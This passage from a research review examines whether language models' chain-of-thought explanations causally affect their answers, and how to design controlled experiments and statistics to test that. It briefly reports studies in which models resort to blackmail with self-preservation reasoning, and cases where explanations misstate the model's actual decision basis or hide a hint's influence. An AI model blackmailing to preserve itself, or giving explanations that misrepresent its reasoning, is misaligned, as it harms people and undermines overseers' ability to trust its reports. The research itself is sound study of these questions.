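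The experiment used two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B. When a name in Qwen3-4B's text was replaced and the model continued from there, it reached the predicted new answer 88.2% of the time. On this task, the model clearly uses what it has written. The steps are only intermediate results, with no reasons, and according to the theory, these are what a model should need to write down.

The researchers also used activation patching. Without changing the text, they replaced the model's activations at the name with those from a run in which it had written the other name. The model then gave the predicted answer 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they patched a random position.

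Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing text overstates how much a model relies on its steps. They suggest that some edits change the answer only because the model rereads text that the edit has made inconsistent. But patching is also a weaker intervention than editing, because they patched one layer at a time and left the original name in the text. Even when they patched the underlying fact in the prompt, the answer changed as predicted only 83% of the time. Part of the 11-point difference may therefore come from the limits of patching.

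With Qwen3-1.7B, patching produced the predicted answer 68% of the time on two-step paths and 30% of the time on six-step paths. This smaller model seems to have used its written steps less reliably on the longer paths, where it should have needed them most. These results include only the 120 of 250 problems that the model originally solved in the right format.

#### Checklists and traces

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on more realistic tasks. In one, a model graded a chemistry answer by marking six to eight statements as true or false, each worth a set number of points, and then gave the total. The researchers changed an entry and asked for the total again. They made similar edits in tasks on fact-checking, verifying claims about tables, and predicting the output of short programs. They turned off the built-in reasoning mode in models that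 had one.

The table shows how often a model's final answer matched what its intermediate text implied, averaged over the 12 models.

| Task | Model's own text | Edited text |
|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 63% | 58% |
| Fact-checking | 70% | 55% |
| Claims about tables | 29% | 48% |
| Output of programs | 46% | 30% |

Somov and colleagues emphasise a different figure, the share of cases in which a model's answer matched both its own text and the edited text. On three of the four tasks, that share is about 18 to 23 points lower than the share that matched the model's own text. Some gap is almost inevitable, because matching both texts is a stricter condition than matching one. Comparing how often answers matched each text separately gives mixed results. On claims about tables, the models' answers matched the edited text more often than their own.

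Models followed edited explanations much less often than their own when they could find the answer in another way. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave an output that matched its own trace of a program 74% of the time, but matched an edited trace only 17% of the time. It still had the program and could work out the output from that. In grading, where the total depends directly on the checklist, the strongest models followed edited checklists about as often as their own.

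A low rate of following edits can be good or bad for accuracy, depending on whether the edits are correct. If researchers put a false value into a program's trace, a model that ignores it may still give the correct output. But if a doctor corrects an entry in a diagnostic checklist, the diagnosis should change with it.

Models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one, which suggests that changing an explanation can more easily make an answer wrong than make it right. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because corrections were made only where the model's first attempt was wrong, and those cases were probably harder.

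### When models repair or reject an edit

When an experimenter inserts an error into an explanation, the model can correct it without mentioning it. If the text contains "5! = 100", for example, the model may still answer 120. The experimenter would count that answer as unchanged, but this wouldn't show that the explanation had no influence, because the model may have used the rest of it to notice the mistake.

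*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compares a score based on deleting steps with human judgements of whether explanations were faithful, and finds that the score can be misleading. The score was almost unrelated to the human judgements when the model's answer was wrong, and tended to run opposite to them when it was right. A model that had really solved a problem could work out the answer again after losing a step, so its explanation was scored as unfaithful. A justification made up for a fixed answer could be scored as faithful because it was so closely tied to that answer that the model couldn't recover from a deletion.

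Measuring sufficiency has a similar problem. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) warns that "shortcut" steps, which recover the answer by themselves, can distort the measure for any explanation that contains them. A sentence that just states the answer would be a shortcut, whether or not any reasoning led to that answer.

Edited text also differs from what the model would have written. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared artificial edits with new continuations sampled from the model itself. On decision-making tasks, the edits had smaller and less stable effects. An experimenter who used only such edits could underestimate how much the decision depended on the text.

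If the model continues writing after a deletion, the deleted idea can also come back. Macar and colleagues therefore count how many times they have to resample before the idea stays out, and only then measure its effect. In scenarios where models resort to blackmail, they found that sentences about self-preservation had little effect on the outcome, even though these sentences look like the motive.

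The same researchers found that a hint in the prompt can influence the answer through many small changes across the explanation, even if the model never mentions the hint. Deleting one sentence at a time could easily miss this kind of influence.

High necessity isn't a good target either. When Basu and Chakraborty changed their prompt to ask DeepSeek-V3.2 to go through the signs of sentiment in a review one by one, step necessity rose from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%. They nevertheless propose rewarding models during training whenever deleting a step changes the answer. A model could earn that reward by making its answers fragile, without getting more of them right. They have tried this training on a 1.5-billion-parameter model but haven't yet measured its step necessity afterward.

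## What experiment would show a real benefit?

If editing an explanation changes the model's answer, the model used the explanation, but the explanation may not have improved the answer. To show a benefit, an experimenter has to compare how many questions the model answers correctly when it explains first and when it answers directly. A gain from explaining first could come from the reasons given, the extra computation, the new prompt, or an answer stated in the explanation that the model copies. The experimenter can separate these causes by testing the same model on the same questions under further conditions, called arms.

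### The arms

| What comes before the answer | Rival account that the arm tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing (direct answering) | Explaining makes no difference |
| Filler of the same length | Any extra tokens would help as much |
| The question, repeated | The model gains only from reading the question twice |
| The model's own explanation | None: this is the arm that the others explain |
| Its own explanation with the answer masked | The model copies an answer from the text |
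| Its own explanation with the words shuffled | Relevant words help even if they form no argument |
| An explanation of another question | Any fluent reasoning would help |
| Another model's explanation for the same answer | Any competent case for that answer would help |
| Nothing, with an explanation after the answer | The request for an explanation changes the answer |
| Nothing, with a vote over many direct answers | The same computing cost would buy as much accuracy another way |

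The experimenter first has the model explain and then answer every question, and saves the explanations. In each arm that needs a text, the experimenter pastes in the saved explanation or its replacement, and the model answers immediately. As a check, pasting in the saved explanations should give the same accuracy as the original run.

The replacement texts should match the explanation in length. Asking the model for a longer or shorter explanation won't achieve this because, as Wang and Reid point out, such a prompt also changes the content.

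Repeating a question may help a language model answer it. At each position, a transformer can use only the text so far, so it processes the start of a question before it has seen the end. If the question is repeated, the model can use the whole first copy while processing the second. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) claims this benefit in its title. Since many explanations begin by restating the question, some of their benefit could come from the restatement.

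Masking the answer is hard because the text can contain it in more than one form. In the TV sum, the experimenter would hide "7.2%" and the letter of the option, but the text also gives the answer as 0.072. Leaving 0.072 in lets the model copy the answer by moving the decimal point, while hiding it removes the intermediate result that should be most useful. The experimenter could run both versions and report the two results as a range.

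An explanation of another question is more natural text than a row of dots, so it is less likely to confuse the model. The experimenter should mask the answer in that explanation too, because a closing "so the answer is B" could push the model towards B. The arm with another model's explanation can include only questions on which both models gave the same answer. Those questions are probably easier than average, so the experimenter has to recalculate the other arms' accuracy on the same subset.

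The vote uses about as much computation as an explanation. If explaining makes a reply about ten times as long, the model could instead answer directly about ten times, with some randomness, and the most common answer would count. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time. If it has a 60% chance of being right on every question, a majority of 11 independent answers would be right about 75% of the time. If it is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, voting would not improve its accuracy.

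Researchers have used controls like these for years. *Can language models learn from explanations in context?* (Lampinen et al., 2022) compared explanations in the prompt with scrambled and unrelated ones. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) applies a similar control to judgements of grammar. A model reads an explanation of the relevant rule, written by another language model, and then chooses the more acceptable of two sentences. In the control, it reads about the "null quotative", a construction unrelated to any of the test sentences. This text is also about grammar, so a gain over the control can't come just from reading linguistic prose.

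Both designs show how to match a replacement text to an explanation. But the model receives explanations instead of writing its own for the question it is answering, so the results can't show whether explaining first helps it.

### Several arms on the same questions

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) came closer to the full design in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*. They saved the chains of thought of three open models and altered them in various ways. They then gave each model its own altered text and made it answer straight after the words "Thus, the answer is". The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would give 25%.

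| Text before the answer | OLMo-3.1-32B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 44.4 | 47.0 |
| Random words | 22.2 | 38.9 | 47.5 |
| Own chain, words shuffled | 48.0 | 55.6 | 69.7 |
| Own chain, lines shuffled | 55.6 | 71.2 | 78.8 |
| Own chain | 58.1 | 71.2 | 78.8 |

DeepSeek's accuracy rose by about 32 points with its own chain of thought and by half a point with random words, so almost all of the total effect was a content effect. For OLMo, the total effect was 22 points, but the content effect was 36 because random words lowered its accuracy by almost 14 points. The random words seem to have disrupted OLMo, so its content effect is much larger than what a user would gain from an explanation.

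DeepSeek's chain of thought still produced 23 points of its 32-point gain when its words were put in random order. This suggests that the argument itself may contribute little. But shuffled text can still contain the answer, so a proper test would require both masking the answer and shuffling the words in the same text.

Chen and colleagues combined masking with shuffled lines on competition mathematics. GPT-OSS-120B got 4% right without a chain of thought and 91.3% with it. When the researchers masked every occurrence of the correct answer, it still got 73.3% right, and shuffling the lines as well only lowered this to 71.3%. Copying therefore can't explain most of the gain. But when the model had reached a wrong answer, that answer stayed in the text, and masking the correct one may have made the model more likely to give the wrong one. Masking whichever answer the model had reached would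 be a fairer test.

Shuffling lines lowered scores by less than half a point on the mathematics problems but by between 2 and 10 points on the programming problems, although Chen and colleagues also claim that the drop was under half a point for all models in all three subjects. They say they studied only how a model extracts an answer from a finished chain of thought, not how it writes one.

### When explanations help an observer

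*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, contains the best published example of swapping in another model's explanation, though the experiment had a different purpose. It tested whether a model's explanations help an observer predict what the model will do. For example, the model reads a patient's age, symptoms and test results, answers whether the patient has heart disease and gives an explanation. The observer, another language model, then predicts the first model's answer for a similar patient who differs in one or two details, once without the explanation and once with it.

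The researchers score explanations by how much of the possible improvement they deliver:

score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Gemma 3 4B, the observers' accuracy rose from 70.4% to 81.2%. This was a gain of 10.8 points out of a possible 29.6, which gives a score of about 36.5%. That was the highest score among 18 models, and the lowest was 11.0%. The test used 7,000 pairs of cases from medicine, business and ethics.

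A good explanation from any source might help an observer as much as the model's own. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used the three best models from each family.

| Family | Score with own explanation | Score with another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
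| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were always more useful than another model's, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. The differences were statistically significant but small. Roughly nine-tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a model that had no access to how the first one had decided.

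Some of the benefit also came from reducing the observers' tendency to predict changes that didn't happen. When the model's answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% with one. The two strongest observers gained about 5 points from explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12.

In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation misled every observer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation was that it preferred not to intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, contrary to its explanation.

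Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, ran a similar test with questions about short passages. Chains of thought raised the observer's accuracy by 18 to 24 points, while explanations written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4 points. But the chains may also have helped the observer answer the questions directly, apart from anything they revealed about the model. In one successful prediction, the chain states that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the next question asks when that office was founded, so the observer could take the answer from the chain. Llama's chains raised accuracy by 24.0 points when used to predict Llama itself, and still raised it by 18.2 points when used to predict other models.

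In another paper by Hong and Roth, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations also helped human observers. The test used StrategyQA, and explanations given after the answer helped language-model observers slightly more than chains of thought did. The advantage of chains of thought therefore seems to depend on the task.

None of this shows that explaining improved the models' own answers. Mayne and colleagues state that they studied whether an explanation describes the model's reasoning, regardless of whether it contributed to the answer. They randomly varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer. An explanation can be very useful to an observer without making the model more accurate. If a model labelled film reviews by counting exclamation marks and explained this every time, an observer could predict its labels almost perfectly, but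 many of the labels would be wrong.

### Is the baseline a fair one?

Even an experiment with the right conditions can go wrong if the model reasons when it should answer directly. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) turned thinking off or to its lowest setting in six models and looked for reasoning in the visible replies. On open-ended mathematics questions, they found it in 99.7% of replies. When they also told the models to answer "directly without any reasoning", 62% of replies still contained some. In one example, Qwen3-32B was asked for the area of a rectangle whose length is twice its width and whose diagonal is 5√5. Despite the instruction, it set up an equation, found a width of 5 and a length of 10, and then gave the area.

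Lei and colleagues also tried a stricter method, starting the reply with "The answer is" and an opened answer box. The table shows the average accuracy of three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all with thinking off.

| Type of question | No further control | Told to answer directly | Forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 83.9% | 83.9% | 74.7% |
| Multiple choice | 77.7% | 72.7% | 59.9% |
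| Open-ended | 83.8% | 71.6% | 32.8% |

On open-ended questions, the choice of baseline changes the total effect by 51 points. When thinking is switched off, the models still explain, so the measured benefit of explaining is too small. The forced opening probably makes the measured benefit too large, because reasoning models have had little training in answering this way. Some left the box empty or wrote their working inside it, and these replies could count as wrong even if the model was able to find the answer.

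It would be better to keep every question, report how many replies contained reasoning, and give results for more than one baseline. Discarding the replies that contain reasoning would leave mainly the easier questions. Rewording the questions can also make a direct baseline easier to obtain. Qwen3-32B answered 10.5% of a set of multiple-choice questions without any other text, and 62.5% after Lei and colleagues rewrote them to propose an answer and ask whether it was correct. But this rewording also raises the score for guessing to 50%.

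Chen and colleagues had the same problem when they removed the chain of thought. When OLMo and DeepSeek could write freely, they started reasoning again, and so got 28% and 46% right on competition mathematics. With the forced opening, both scored 0%.

A baseline can also fail because of the format. On programming problems with the forced opening, DeepSeek scored 0% with no text before the answer and 20.6% after random words. Without any text before the answer, it probably didn't produce code that the tests could run. An experimenter who trusted this baseline would report that filler helps a lot, when it probably doesn't.

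Experimenters can catch many such faults by counting unreadable answers separately from wrong ones and checking some by hand. A score well below guessing, such as Kimi-K2.5's 3% on film reviews, is a clear warning, but a slightly lower score may be due to chance. OLMo's 22.2% after random words is within sampling error of the 25% expected from guessing on 198 questions.

### Training one model for each condition

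Even with everything else held constant, switching a reasoning model between explaining first and answering directly compares a format it has practised extensively with one it has hardly practised. To remove this difference, an experimenter can train two copies of the same base model on the same questions and answers, including explanations before the answers for only one copy. The experimenter then tests each copy in the format it learned.

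Training on explanations can improve a model's answers even when it doesn't explain first, as Wadhwa and colleagues found. An experiment should therefore test the trained model both with and without an explanation before the answer. *From Detection to Understanding* (2026) does this with Qwen3-VL-8B on ten tasks about unusual events in traffic. The average score was 52.9% after training on answers alone. After training with reasoning, it was 53.9% when the model answered directly and 54.4% when it reasoned first. Reasoning before the answer accounted for only half a point of the 1.5-point gain, which comparing just the first and last scores would not have shown.

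*From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) reports much larger gains on a task that requires judgement. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, had to answer from conflicting evidence or refuse. With the shortest prompt, the versions trained on reasoning scored 11.6 and 16.8 points higher for answer quality than those trained on answers alone. The versions trained on reasoning also had 3% to 6% more training examples, which probably explains little of the difference. These results suggest that explanations help with more than calculation, but the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of training on reasoning from the benefit of writing it before the answer.

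Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments in *Scale or Reason?*. They had a large model, Qwen3-235B, respond to the same prompts with thinking on and off. They then trained separate models of five sizes on each set of responses. The table shows the changes in accuracy from training with thinking, in percentage points, using 1.3 million general examples.

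| Questions | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, open-ended | +16.4 | +23.5 | +12.5 | +14.0 | +8.1 |
| General, multiple choice | −6.1 | −0.2 | +3.6 | +5.2 | +8.1 |
| Mathematics, open-ended | +4.7 | +19.6 | +15.5 | +21.3 | +21.1 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | +1.3 | +14.8 | +10.6 | +21.8 | +14.7 |

These gains extend well beyond mathematics. But when the training data was 300,000 mathematical examples instead, the models trained with thinking did worse on general open-ended questions at every model size, by 1.6 to 23.6 points. So whether reasoning helps depends on the training data as well as the task.

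Boizard and colleagues say that the two groups differed only in the format of their training responses. But the group trained on Qwen3-235B's responses with thinking on probably also learned from better final answers, which would make the effect of reasoning look larger. The responses with thinking off may still have contained reasoning, since Lei and colleagues found plenty of it in that mode. That would make the effect look smaller. A cleaner experiment would give both groups the same final answers and remove all reasoning from one set.

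Such experiments are expensive. The responses with thinking were 5 to 20 times as long, and each training run used 16 costly H100 GPUs. The researchers also had to find a suitable learning rate for each size and format. Ideally, an experimenter would repeat each run several times to rule out luck.

As with the vote, the computation used for reasoning might be better used elsewhere. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7B model trained without reasoning was about as accurate as a 3B model trained with it, and took a fifth as much computation to train. Reasoning compared better on open-ended questions, especially in models with at least 7 billion parameters.

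### How many questions are enough?

Many of the effects in dispute are only a few points, so the number of questions matters. Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions both ways, with these invented results:

| | Right when answering directly | Wrong when answering directly |
|---|---|---|
| Right after explaining | 550 | 70 |
| Wrong after explaining | 50 | 330 |

Accuracy rises from 60% to 62%. The 880 questions with the same result both ways tell us nothing about which way is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the other 120. With b for the questions that the model got right only with the explanation and c for those it got right only without it,

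χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (70 − 50)² / (70 + 50) = 3.33

If explaining made no difference, chance would produce a statistic at least this large about 7% of the time (p ≈ 0.07), slightly above the usual 5% threshold. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which here gives 3.01 and a p-value of about 0.08. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) calculates the probability exactly, treating each question on which the two results differ as a fair coin toss. This method also gives about 0.08 here.

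With 4,000 questions and the same rates, b is 280 and c is 200. The gain is still two points, but

χ² = (280 − 200)² / (280 + 200) = 13.3

and p is about 0.0003. The extra questions have to be new ones. Running the original 1,000 four times would reduce the randomness in the model's answers, but not the chance that those particular questions happened to suit explanations.

Pairing the results by question makes a large difference to p. If the experimenter treated the 60% and 62% as coming from two unrelated sets of 1,000 questions, p would be about 0.36. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the difference on each question instead of comparing two overall scores.

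An experimenter should also calculate the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect, before running it. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes 80% as a common minimum and shows that power depends on the number of questions, the size of the effect and how often the two conditions agree. If explaining first gained two points at the rates above, a test with 1,000 questions would detect the gain only about 45% of the time. Reaching 80% would take about 2,350 questions.

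Explaining may still help even if the result misses the threshold. With 1,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −0.1 to 4.1 points, so the benefit could be as large as four points. Showing that explaining has almost no effect requires a narrow interval around zero. At these rates, an interval of one point either way would take about 4,600 questions. GPQA Diamond has 198, which would give an interval of almost five points either way.

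Gains and losses from explaining first can cancel out, so the experimenter should also run direct answering twice and count how many results differ by chance. If many more results differ between direct answering and explaining first, the explanation affects the answers even if accuracy stays the same.

### Reading the results

In another invented experiment, a model gets 60% of questions right directly, 63% after filler and 72% after its own explanation. Then

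total effect = 72 − 60 = 12 points

effect of added length = 63 − 60 = 3 points

content effect = 72 − 63 = 9 points

The other arms can divide the content effect further. Suppose accuracy is 69% when the experimenter masks the answer in the explanation, and 65% when the experimenter also shuffles the words. Then the stated answer accounts for three of the nine points, the order of the words for four, and the words themselves for two. If the model gets 61% right when it explains afterwards, the prompt accounts for at most a point or so of the total effect. If a vote over direct answers using the same compute reaches 66%, explaining first is still six points better.

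This division describes only how the model uses a finished text. To test whether the model needed its reasons to reach the answer as it wrote, the experimenter would have to change an early step and let the model write the rest again.

The table shows how to interpret the main patterns, assuming the baseline is sound and the test has enough questions to distinguish equal performance from an inconclusive result.

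| Pattern of results | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Direct answering, filler and own explanation are equal, and few individual answers change | Decorative |
| All three are equal, but many individual answers change | Due to content, with gains and losses that cancel out |
| Own explanation equals direct answering, and filler is worse | The content only makes up for harm done by the filler, so a user gains nothing |
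| Own explanation equals filler, and both beat direct answering | Computational |
| Own explanation beats filler, and filler equals direct answering | Due to content |
| Own explanation beats filler, and filler beats direct answering | Partly computational and partly due to content |
| Explaining afterwards brings the same gain as explaining first | Due to the prompt, so the explanation may be decorative |
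| Repeating the question brings the same gain | Computational, or due to a second reading of the question |
| An explanation of another question brings the same gain | Computational, or due to a general effect of fluent reasoning |
| Masking the answer removes the gain | Due to the stated answer, though the reasons may have helped to produce it |
| The gain survives masking, but not masking and shuffling together | Due to content that depends on the order of the words, such as an argument or a calculation |
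| The gain survives masking and shuffling together | Due to content, but to relevant words or results and not to the argument |
| Another model's explanation for the same answer works as well | Due to content that isn't specific to the model's own explanation |
| Own explanation is worse than direct answering and filler | Due to content, which is harmful |
| A vote at equal cost does as well as the explanation | A real gain, but one that the user could get without an explanation |
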